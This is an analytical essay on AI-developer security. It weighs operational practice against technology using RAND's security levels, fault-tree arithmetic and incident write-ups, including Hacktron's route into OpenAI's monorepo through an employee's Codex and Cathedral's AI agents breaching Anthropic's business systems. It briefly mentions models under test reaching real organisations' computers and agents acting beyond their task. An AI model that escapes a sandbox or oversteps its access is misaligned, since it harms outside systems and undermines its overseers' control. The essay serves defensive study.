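# Whether Operational Practice Is the Binding Constraint on AI System Security

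## What is being secured, and how to tell which constraint binds

AI system security is the protection of AI models, and of the data, code and computers around them, against theft, tampering and misuse. Companies that build the most capable models have to keep outsiders away from valuable files, as any software company does, and also keep the models themselves from acting where they aren't authorised to. Developers have failed at both. They have leaked source code and left internal files open to the public, and in 2026 some let models under test reach the computers of real organisations.

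Known controls would probably have prevented many of these failures, which suggests that the way organisations run their systems is holding AI security back. The competing explanation is that the technology is not good enough, because no amount of diligence will make today's models fully predictable or reliably keep a determined intelligence service out of a data centre connected to the internet. Each explanation may be right for some assets and some attackers, so it makes sense to start with what is being protected and from whom.

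### The assets

An AI developer has at least six things to protect.

- Model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate about 750 words once somebody has the weights.
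- Research insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. According to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.
- Source code, both for training models and for the products that run on them.
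- Customer data: the prompts, documents and passwords that customers hand over.
- Test and training systems, meaning the computers on which developers train models and try out what they can do, with all the accounts and network connections those computers hold.
- The conduct of deployed agents. An agent is a model that acts through tools: it runs commands, edits files, sends messages. A thief need not take anything here, because the damage lies in what the agent does.

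Weights and insights call for different defences. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, and RAND chose to start with them partly because moving that much data is easier to notice, and partly because most work with a model does not require reading the raw weights. By contrast, participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. But a thief needs computing power and skilled staff to use an insight, while stolen weights work at once. A developer might reasonably protect its weights against states and its insights only against professional opportunists.

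For test systems and deployed agents, loss of control is a bigger worry than copying. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe it as a state in which people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to code and infrastructure in time to prevent serious harm. This state can develop gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

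### The attackers

RAND sorts attack operations into five classes by staff, time and money, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse these classes. The first covers an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The second covers a professional opportunist with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some equipment of his own. The third covers a crime syndicate, comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. The fourth covers a standard operation by a leading state group, comparable to a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. The top nations can mount more than a hundred of these a year. The fifth covers the handful of operations that those nations care about most, each comparable to a thousand specialists working for several years with up to $1 billion.

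RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, in the same class as the crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Insiders have much less money and skill, but they already have access.

These classes describe people with budgets, so a model acting outside its task fits none of them. It most resembles an insider, because it may already hold passwords and run commands inside the company's network. It may also work faster than anyone can supervise. If a model uses a computer outside a test to try to get a good score, a breach has occurred, whether or not malice explains the behaviour.

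The classes are not fixed. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal from the US policy institute IFP, predicts that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources. If it is right, one professional will be able to do some of what took ten in 2024.

RAND matches a security level to each class. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateurs; at SL2, most professional opportunists; at SL3, crime syndicates and insiders; at SL4, most standard operations by leading state groups. An SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its terms from this scale. The scale measures protection against theft, so a developer could in principle reach SL4 for its weights and still have an agent that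 deletes a customer's files.

### Where practice ends and technology begins

Operational practice means how an organisation runs its systems, including who gets access, what staff review and monitor, how releases go out, and who responds to incidents. Core technology means the model's own behaviour and the security technology around it, such as isolation software and protective hardware. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from an industry body of leading developers, lists both. Least privilege, the rule that a person, program or agent gets only the access its present task needs, is practice, as is requiring two administrators to cooperate on a critical operation. Encrypting the weights is technology, though somebody still has to decide who holds the keys.

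Technology and practice are hard to separate in any working system. A sandbox, meant to isolate a program or model from other systems, is technology, while checking that it has no openings is practice. Carlucci and colleagues had the same difficulty when they reconstructed the controls of a generic frontier laboratory from public documents. They found mechanisms that restrict access, limit commands and confine agents, but no one whose stated job is to write and maintain the policies these mechanisms enforce. Each mechanism is "only as tight as its policy content". Such people may well exist inside the companies, since the finding concerns only the public record. Still, an outsider who reads that a laboratory uses sandboxes learns little about what a model inside one can reach.

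Technology can also replace some operational practices. RAND's measures for SL3 include enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on staff to comply, although someone then has to maintain the code.

A breach is a failure of practice if correctly configuring, maintaining and monitoring the tools the organisation already owned would have prevented it. Otherwise, the limit was technology. Some cases are hard to classify under this rule. For example, if a company could have bought better isolation software but chose not to, it has a gap in its technology that resulted from a management decision.

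Expert opinion gives initial support to the view that operational practice is the binding constraint where attackers are weak. Specialists in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several routes to research insights as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. The researchers attributed the success of these routes mainly to "human and process failures" on the defender's side. But these are feasibility ratings from twenty people. They do not establish how often attackers use such routes or how much damage follows, and both matter for deciding what to fix.

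### The marginal test

For a given asset and attacker, a constraint binds if relieving it would reduce expected loss more than the same effort would anywhere else. Expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do. Because the test concerns the next unit of effort, a cause that appears in most past incidents does not necessarily pass it, and neither does a weakness that looks alarming by itself.

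The idea comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) argued against giving poor countries long lists of reforms. They reasoned that governments have limited administrative and political capacity and should use it where it yields "the biggest bang for the reform buck". In their model an economy has many distortions, each one a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. Reducing a distortion slightly has a direct benefit, written λ, and a side effect on every other distorted market. Nobody can work out most of the side effects in advance, so they recommend reducing the distortions with the largest λ, where the direct benefit is likely to outweigh the side effects.

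Two of their results also apply to security. The first is that the largest distortion may not be the binding constraint. Abolishing even a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will barely affect growth if firms don't want to invest. Likewise, a severe software flaw on a machine that gives no access to the model weights may matter less than a mediocre password on one that does. The second is that fixing one problem can make another worse. In their example, cutting the tariff on an input can reduce welfare if a tariff still protects the finished product, because the cheaper input draws more resources into an industry that is already too large. Similarly, if a security team makes the official file store painful to use, engineers may keep private copies.

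Growth diagnostics has a mixed record. Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, objects that the method seldom yields priorities, because almost any issue can be shown to be a major constraint in some context. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that after more than a decade of practice it is still hard to rule finance out. "Operational practice" could easily become the same sort of catch-all, since almost every breach involves somebody who might have done something differently. The best protection is to name the asset and the attacker, and to put at least rough numbers on the alternatives, so that the claim can be proved wrong.

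### Several separate ways in

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the total supply of a good shared by a whole community can be the sum, the minimum or the maximum of what people contribute. It is the minimum when each person is responsible for one link in a chain, and the maximum when a single success is enough for everybody.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these cases to computer security, using the example of a city wall. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, effort anywhere helps, but if attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only work at that point helps. In the lowest-point case, the person with the least to gain from security, relative to the cost of their effort, sets the level for everyone, and if people's costs differ, reliability falls as their number grows. For an AI developer, this would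 mean that each additional team or supplier with access to the weights could be the low point.

Real systems are seldom that simple, because attackers try more than one place and do not always succeed at the weakest. Engineers handle this with fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to combinations of failures in its components (Andrews and Lunt, *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*). In the simplest tree, any single component failure is enough to make the system fail. This tree fits theft of weights fairly well, because RAND found that different kinds of attack can often be independent paths to the weights, and that extra spending against one kind does not make up for gaps against another.

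Suppose there are three ways in, with probabilities of success p1, p2 and p3, and that success on one says nothing about success on another. The defender is safe only if all three hold, so

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3).

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. "Points saved" means how many percentage points the total falls after halving that one probability.

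| | Practice fails | Model behaviour fails | Isolation technology fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal: probability | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 29.4% |
| Criminal: points saved by halving | 8.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 | |
| State: probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 87.4% |
| State: points saved by halving | 2.7 | 0.7 | 25.2 | |

Practice is the binding constraint against the criminal, but isolation technology is the binding one against the state, by a wide margin. This is true even though practice fails more often against the state (0.30) than against the criminal (0.20), because repairing one route only helps when every other route holds. Halving the practice failure against the state removes 15 points of risk on that route, but the model route holds 90% of the time and the isolation route only 20%, so overall risk falls by 2.7 points (15 × 0.9 × 0.2). In most cases where better practice would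 have stopped the state, it still gets in through the isolation layer.

The example has so far assumed that halving any type of failure costs the same, which will rarely be true. Practice remains the better buy against the criminal until halving its failures costs more than about 2.3 times as much as halving the model's. Isolation remains the better buy against the state until halving its failures costs more than about nine times as much as halving those of practice. If better isolation technology does not exist yet, a developer facing a state may have to spend its money on practice this year, even though it needs isolation more.

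The comparison also depends on how much a unit of effort reduces each failure rate. PTC's *Unequal Event Probabilities*, part of a software maker's manual, covers the case where equal effort takes an equal number of points off either failure, and still recommends working on the more probable one. The advantage is much smaller in that case. In the criminal's row, one point off practice lowers the total by 0.88 of a point, and one point off isolation lowers it by 0.72. The large differences in the table come from assuming that effort halves a failure rate, which is plausible for a neglected control but less so for one that a team has already improved.

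The binding constraint can also change. If the developer in the state's row cut isolation failures from 0.80 to 0.10, the total would fall to about 43%. Halving practice failures would then lower it by about 12 points, compared with 3 for halving isolation failures again, so practice would become the binding constraint against the state as well.

The routes are certainly not fully independent, since an attacker who is good at one is often good at others. Suppose instead that they overlap completely, so that the total probability of success is the largest of the three, as on Varian's wall. The criminal then succeeds 20% of the time and the state 80%. Halving the probability of success through the practice route lowers the criminal's total by ten points, and halving it for the isolation route lowers the state's by forty. In each case, halving either of the other two probabilities changes nothing,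 so the same two constraints bind as under independence.

In a small model by Varian, the attacker and the defender each weigh the cost of effort against what they stand to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the ratio is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps trying. A state that badly wants a frontier model is likely to keep trying, while a criminal with many other targets is more likely to give up.

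Estimates for the criminal's row will probably be better than those for the state's row. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what the three weaker classes of attacker can do than about what the two state classes can do. Many of the national security specialists among them also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### When harm takes two failures

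Some harms need two things to go wrong together. For an agent to damage an outside system during a test, say, it has to attempt something beyond its task, and the sandbox has to have an opening. If the probabilities are a and b, and the two failures are independent, then

P(harm) = ab.

If a is 0.10 and b is 0.20 (also invented figures), the risk is 2%, and halving either a or b lowers it to 1%. Neither binds alone unless one is easier to fix, which is usually the case. If closing the sandbox takes an engineer a week and making the model less inclined to stray takes months of retraining, the sandbox is the binding constraint, even if everyone agrees that the model's behaviour is the deeper problem.

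This arithmetic is the case for defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one failure is not enough for a breach. RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer fails one time in five, two layers fail together 4% of the time, four layers 0.16%, and eight about once in 390,000. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. If a single administrator's account can switch off all eight, they amount to one layer against an attacker who takes over that account. In the agent example, if the model strays only when it has already found an opening, the risk is as high as 10%, five times what the formula gives.

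Carlucci and colleagues have a more basic objection to fault trees, which applies to both formulas. Fault trees trace harm to parts that fail, but in a complicated organisation harm can also arise when every part does what it should. Their example is code review, where reviewers examine each change separately and may judge every one correctly, while the combined permissions widen month by month. No reviewer has made a mistake, so there is no failure to assign a probability to.

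## What incident records and exposure surveys show

To apply the marginal test, a developer needs at least rough probabilities for each way an attacker could get in. Past incidents are the obvious source, but incident reports mostly describe what leaked and who found it. They rarely establish whether better practice or better technology would have prevented the leak, so someone has to sort the incidents on that basis before counting them.

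### Four questions for sorting an incident

1. Did a known control exist at the time? Name it before going further, because after any incident it is easy to think of something that would have helped.
2. Was it in force where the loss occurred? A company-wide policy doesn't count if the affected app or account was outside it.
3. Would it have stopped the loss? The answer can be "partly", since some controls only shorten an exposure.
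4. Would a better model or better security technology have stopped the loss without that control?

If an available control would have prevented the loss but was not in force, and better technology would not have prevented it, the failure was in operational practice. If better technology would also have worked, the organisation had two possible fixes and should start with the cheaper one. If no control existed, or the loss happened with the control in force, the limit was technology, assuming that some achievable technology would have helped. If nothing would have helped, the organisation can only keep less on the system.

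Most public cases are exposures, meaning outsiders could have read the data, whether or not anyone did. The questions apply to these too, but an exposure should not be counted as a theft.

### Grok Build

Grok Build lets people describe an app to Grok, SpaceXSI's AI model, and publish the result from the same chat window. The security firm Claroc collected 43,601 addresses of published apps and tried 43,551 of them, according to Popular AI (2026), *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers. Some contained confidential data*. Of the 37,571 apps still online, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without sign-in, Claroc reported in November 2026. Using automated screening and manual review, it estimated that about one in ten of the open apps held sensitive or internal information, and that about 2% held material it rated high or critical.

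That makes roughly 3,600 sensitive apps and 700 serious ones. They included a roster of more than 3,500 hospital employees, an intensive care patient's clinical briefing, and a timesheet app that sent 18 plain-text passwords to every visitor's browser. Staff at SpaceXSI and its social network X made 24 of the open apps, including a sales map covering 594 accounts. Most of the rest were games, calculators and landing pages that their creators presumably meant to be public, so 94.7% is not a failure rate. The 2% figure is a much better guide to the harm.

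Claroc did not have to guess any addresses. Each one starts with random words that have up to 38 bits of randomness (about 275 billion combinations), according to Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. But Grok Build put those words in the hostname, the part of an address that browsers look up in the internet's public directory of names (DNS), and commercial services keep records of those lookups. Google puts its random characters after the hostname, so DNS lookups do not include them.

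SpaceXSI and Claroc describe the sharing setting differently. A representative of Cursor, the coding-tool company that SpaceX bought in August, said that apps are private by default and become public only when their creators choose to share them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* reports that Claroc's co-founder found "Anyone with the link" already selected when he went to publish. Both accounts can be true, because an app stays private until its creator clicks "publish", and a creator who wants to show it to only a few colleagues may then leave the preselected option unchanged. SpaceXSI added that publishing takes several steps, including a legal notice, and that its employees' accounts start on "Only you".

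Grok's account on X also called the coverage "incorrect", saying it concerned the app builder on grok.com and not Grok Build (Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok*). This distinction doesn't change the number of open apps, but it matters to anyone compiling incidents because the Grok Build coding assistant had a separate problem in July, when a researcher found it sending entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage (Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026)).

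The relevant control was restricted access, which the same publishing screen offered, but the open apps did not use it. The address weakness was also already known. Three weeks earlier, Claroc had used the same kind of search to find 6,800 shared conversations from Meta's Muse assistant, and Meta paused sharing in response, according to Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*.

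Restricting access would have stopped the exposure wherever somebody applied it, but a private default might not have been enough. If SpaceXSI's staff accounts did start on "Only you", the people who made those 24 apps had changed the setting themselves, and the company would have needed another safeguard, such as a regular search for its own open apps.

Better technology might have prevented some of the harm by itself. Claroc had Grok build two test apps with made-up data. One was a customer list for a four-person sales team, and Grok gave it Google sign-in, but anyone with a Google account could read, edit and delete the records. A model better at writing secure software would have made the app check whether the visitor belonged to the team. Two apps are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, practice was the binding constraint here, because SpaceXSI could probably change a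 preselected option in days. Making a model reliably good at access control would take far longer.

### Lovable

During 2025, Lovable, another service that builds software from descriptions, stopped users from reading the source code and chat histories of other people's public projects. In February 2026, its engineers accidentally restored that access while merging permission systems. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), any user with a project's link could have read this material from 3 February to 20 April. Private projects were not affected.

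Researchers noticed within three weeks, and the first report reached HackerOne, the bug-bounty service that handles Lovable's vulnerability reports, on 22 February. HackerOne closed it and several later ones without telling Lovable's security team, because the documentation Lovable had supplied still described the access as intended. On 20 April a researcher disclosed the problem publicly, and Lovable shipped a fix within two hours. In its first public response, Lovable said that no data breach had occurred (Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*).

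This incident was a failure of practice on all four questions. Two known controls were missing. An automated test that logs in as a stranger before each release and tries to read another user's project would probably have caught the mistake before it reached users. Quickly escalating outside reports could only have shortened the exposure, from 76 days to about 19. The fault was in ordinary permission code, so a better AI model would have made no difference, except perhaps as a code reviewer, and a simple test would have served the same purpose.

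The researcher gives a different account in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*. In this version, HackerOne received a report on 3 March, Lovable marked it as triaged, and the company then protected new projects but left existing ones open for 48 days. The evidence is a test in which the server refused access to a project created in April but returned all the source code of an older one. The test doesn't establish that there was a partial fix, because new projects had been private by default since late 2025, which could produce the same result. Updating documentation whenever permissions change, as Lovable now promises to do, should help if outdated documentation was the cause, but it would not have changed much if staff knew about the fault and fixed only half of it.

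### Counts and surveys

An older case at xAI, the company that originally made Grok, is similar. On 2 March 2025, GitGuardian, which sells a service for finding leaked passwords and keys, alerted an xAI employee that a private key was visible in the employee's code repository. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Anyone who had it could query at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The known control was to cancel the key as soon as the alert arrived, but the alert went to one person, and nobody cancelled the key for two months.

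Meta's bug-bounty programme also left Claroc's report about Muse unanswered, according to Infobae's *Investigadores hallaron más de 6.800 chats privados de la IA Muse* (2026). These cases show that several companies have mishandled outside reports. They do not establish how often this happens or whether it is the industry's weakest point, because researchers tend to go public when a company ignores them, while a problem fixed the day after it is reported rarely makes the news.

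Surveys avoid part of this problem by looking for exposures systematically. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the security company Intruder described a scan of just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services. It found the hosts through certificate transparency logs, the public lists of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Many hosts were running AI software as installed, with no sign-in, because the software shipped with authentication off by default. Intruder also found more than 90 exposed instances of platforms for managing chatbots and agents, where an outsider could have changed the workflows or used the tools connected to them.

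Intruder's most precise result concerns Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server. The researchers sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that listed a connected model, and 31% responded without requiring a password. The sample contained only servers that were reachable from the internet and already showed strangers which model they had, so the 31% does not describe all Ollama servers. Intruder gives no overall failure rate for the million services. It claims AI infrastructure was more exposed and misconfigured than any other software it had investigated, but publishes no comparison figures.

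Intruder sells the scanning that would find these problems, and Claroc specialises in securing apps built with AI (*Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026)). These interests are no reason to dismiss their counts, because other people can check whether an address opens without sign-in. Severity ratings depend on judgement, though, and a firm that sells protection has an incentive to set them high. The counts are also biased towards what each firm's own tools can find, and none of these tools would detect a spy copying files with a valid password.

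The best-known annual reports can show how breaches tend to happen, but not how likely a given organisation is to have one. Verizon compiles its breach report from cases that investigators and other organisations contribute, and IBM's study of breach costs draws on organisations that have already had a breach. Both companies also sell security services, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

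### From counts to a binding constraint

The Grok figures also lack a denominator, because nobody outside the company knows how many Grok apps exist. An app that only its creator opens probably leaves fewer traces in DNS records than one that a whole department uses, so Claroc's sample very likely overrepresents shared apps. Claroc's co-founder said that Lovable, Bolt and Replit also generate addresses that anyone can find through DNS, but that the firm found "by far the most sensitive company data" on Grok. Without app counts for each service, it is unclear whether Grok has worse settings or more businesses simply use it for internal work.

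"Human error" can also be a label for bad design. SpaceXSI says each creator of an open app chose to publish it, but when thousands of people end up with the same unsafe setting, the design of the screen is a more likely cause than the people. Recording these cases as user mistakes rather than a design fault would lead to training, even though changing the default would be cheaper and reach everyone. Both are failures of practice, but in different organisations. SpaceXSI controlled the default, and the hospital group could only control whether its staff used the service. Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* reports Claroc's advice that companies in the hospital group's position check which app builders their employees are using.

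The most serious problem is that some incidents are far easier to discover than others. The following numbers are invented, and damage is in arbitrary units.

| | Careless exposures | Thefts by states |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that each becomes public | 80% | 5% |
| Expected number in the public record | 80 | 0.5 |
| Damage per incident | 1 | 100 |
| Total damage | 100 | 1,000 |

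Careless exposures make up 99% of the public record in this example, but only 9% of the damage. Even after an analyst weights each recorded incident by its severity, carelessness still appears to cause most of the harm, with 80 units of recorded damage compared with an expected 50 from theft. The analyst would also have to correct for the chance of discovery, and nobody has a good estimate of that for state operations.

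Even exposures that are easy to discover may not lead to damage. Claroc documented that strangers could open the Grok apps, but it is unknown whether anyone else collected the data. In the Muse case, Claroc had no evidence of misuse, but it had watched only one of several channels through which people could find the links.

The evidence on ordinary attackers is good enough to act on. Claroc listed the Muse conversations with a single query to a commercial database, and a free public site already held more than 75 captures of the pages. An amateur could easily use either source. The incidents show that such routes were open at several companies, often for weeks, and that most repairs took little effort, such as changing a default, adding a permission test or cancelling a key. For customer data and keys, operational practice is probably the binding constraint on security against amateurs and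 opportunists, unless the developer has already closed these routes.

None of this evidence transfers to the worst losses, because neither Claroc's and Intruder's surveys nor the Lovable and xAI cases involved anyone copying a frontier model's weights. The lack of public reports of such thefts is weak evidence that they don't happen. If someone thinks it is 50% likely that a state has stolen a particular model, and that such a theft would become public one time in twenty, hearing no report should lower their estimate only to about 49%, because silence is almost as likely after a theft as without one.

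## Controlling who can reach code, documents and model weights

The Grok apps and Lovable projects were open to almost anyone who had a link. A developer's own code, research documents and weights normally require a sign-in, so a thief needs an account that already has access, and the damage depends on how much that account can reach. Least privilege limits that reach, and its opposite is standing access, which is permission that stays in force even when no one is using it. Standing access tends to build up because people complain about having too little access but rarely about having too much.

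### A shared repository and one employee's account

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said it kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The five also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Some staff had raised security concerns internally before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

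OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo omits some of its code, along with the weights and other critical details of its models. Both accounts can be true, since code can reveal a lot about a company's projects without containing any weights. An earlier break-in, in which an outsider took details about GPT-4 in 2023, suggests that access to documents was also a problem. OpenAI said that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which would mean that any employee's account was enough to read those details.

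In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's monorepo from outside the company. They first exploited a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public developer forum, where people could sign in with their OpenAI accounts. A misconfiguration in the sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had used the forum, including several OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub. The whole process took less than 72 hours, as Plumb reported in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026).

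By their own account in *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) went no further than using the employee's Codex to open one harmless pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it joins the main code. This proved they had access without exposing anything sensitive to them. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their report.

The researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI usage, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), and OpenAI paid a $6,500 reward. The attack was within the budget of RAND's professional opportunist, although the researchers were skilled specialists. OpenAI could not easily have known about the flaw in the forum software, which another company makes. But it controlled how its sign-in system trusted the forum and how much code one employee's agent could reach. Tighter practice on either would probably have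 kept the researchers out of the monorepo.

### Business software and contractors

AI agents run by the start-up Cathedral Systems broke into Anthropic in under 12 hours through third-party software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral's researchers had already tried for a few days and failed. The break-in gave Cathedral access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

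Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said nobody had accessed customers' conversations with Claude, source code or weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic also switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the vulnerabilities.

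The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke the rules of the bug-bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. An alarming result would help Cathedral, which sells AI-based security to the US government, and hurt Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better with its outside software.

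Infobae concludes that every AI laboratory is really two companies, one that builds models behind strong protections and another that pays salaries and sells licences with the same tools as any ordinary company. This describes the Cathedral case well, but it fits Hacktron's route less well because a public forum led to internal code. Slack doesn't fit neatly on either side, since it is an ordinary office tool where people discuss frontier research.

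*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting the models that developers use internally, says that access given to a third-party contractor let an unauthorised group use Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day its limited release began. The essay does not explain whether the contractor shared the access or lost control of it. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, because the developer can cut off a user.

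### Employees

Insiders can steal information using the access their jobs give them. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. According to Michigan Public's *Chinese national arrested and charged with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* (2024), prosecutors had accused him of taking more than 500 files and of secretly working for two Chinese technology companies while he worked at Google.

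The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, has not gone to trial. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say Alfozan put it there and was not authorized to enter the room or join meetings in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). The complaint says he had asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the leadership sat. A court filing adds that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

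Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and he has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). In November, a judge ordered his release on bail and said there was "no spy story" before the court. By then, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. But they also said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports. The court has set the trial for 20 January.

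By the companies' own accounts, nobody in the Hacktron, Cathedral or Alfozan cases obtained model weights. The people involved reached, or allegedly reached, code, chat and conversation. These sources contain research insights, and hundreds of employees need to use them every day.

### What AI agents change

A coding agent often works under an employee's credentials (the passwords, tokens or keys that prove identity), so it can reach whatever that employee can, including material the employee has forgotten about or never opened. To use invented figures, an engineer who has access to 100,000 files and opens 50 each working day would need about eight years to read them all, so most of that access does no harm in practice. An agent might search the whole collection in an afternoon. According to a description of OpenAI's monorepo, its density and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but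 agents can now sift through that much material.

The prosecutors' description of Alfozan's queries involves the same change on a smaller scale. A room's calendar or a note about who is travelling where is harmless by itself, but an internal search tool can combine such facts in a few minutes for anyone whose account has access.

Agents' accounts can also have too much access. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a starter toolkit for Amazon's agent-hosting service that gave each agent very broad permissions by default, so anyone who took over one agent could reach all the others in the same customer account. Amazon responded by adding a warning to its documentation that these default permissions are only for development and testing. As with Grok Build's sharing setting, a safer default would have protected more people.

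Banning agents from the code would slow engineers down. OpenAI says that more than 92% of its technical staff use Codex, and that engineers who use it get about 70% more pull requests merged. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and engineers who were already producing more code may have been more likely to adopt it. But even a much smaller gain would make a ban hard to sustain.

### Reading, changing and merging

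Access to a code repository has at least three levels. The first lets people read and copy the code. The second also lets them edit a separate version and propose that the company adopt it. The third lets them merge proposed changes into the main version, from which the company builds its products. Read access is enough to steal code, but sabotage usually requires getting a change merged.

Hacktron showed with its pull request that it could propose a change. The researchers did not read the source code or test whether they could merge anything, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much further they could have gone.

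GitHub lets a company require reviews and automatic checks before anyone merges a change, but these controls don't limit who can read the code. GitHub can also restrict an app to chosen repositories, give it read-only access, and issue it credentials that expire after an hour. But the permissions cover whole repositories, as Plumb points out, so the company can't use them to hide one folder of a monorepo from an account that may read another. As a result, a monorepo that is well protected against tampering can still be easy to copy. The usual remedy is to move sensitive code into a separate repository, which makes it harder for engineers to work across projects.

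### Taking inventory and grading it

Access control starts with a list of the assets to protect and the people and programs that can reach them. Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, advises companies to start with the credential each agent uses, then establish what it can read, change and connect to in practice, which may be more than anyone intended. His test is whether the security team can quickly say which credential an agent uses and what that credential can reach.

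The list also has to include models the public never sees. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions models without safeguards kept for testing, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, and less restricted versions for cyber defenders. If stolen, any of these could be more dangerous than the released product. After Cathedral's intrusion, leaving out sales and personnel software would be reckless.

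The security team does most of the work of keeping an inventory, although researchers have to answer its questions. Inventories usually fail by going out of date. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's memoir, describes three or four Codex prototypes circulating at once in a culture with a strong bias to action. Willison (2025) quotes the same memoir on the company's "giant monorepo". New projects in a place like that will often exist for weeks before anybody registers them, so the inventory should come from the sign-in and cloud systems as far as possible.

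The company can then use the grades to decide which items need inconvenient controls. Strict controls on everything are unlikely to last because they take up too much staff time. At a hypothetical company with 400 technical staff, if each person had to make 20 access requests a week and each request took 15 minutes of somebody's time, requests would take 2,000 hours a week, the work of 50 full-time employees. If requests were required only for the top grade, and 40 people each made one a week, they would take ten hours a week.

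Weights and research insights can have different grades, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that protecting insights also requires protecting the weights to an appropriate level, partly because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. They recommend stricter compartments at each higher level, so that fewer machines hold an insight and fewer people know all of it.

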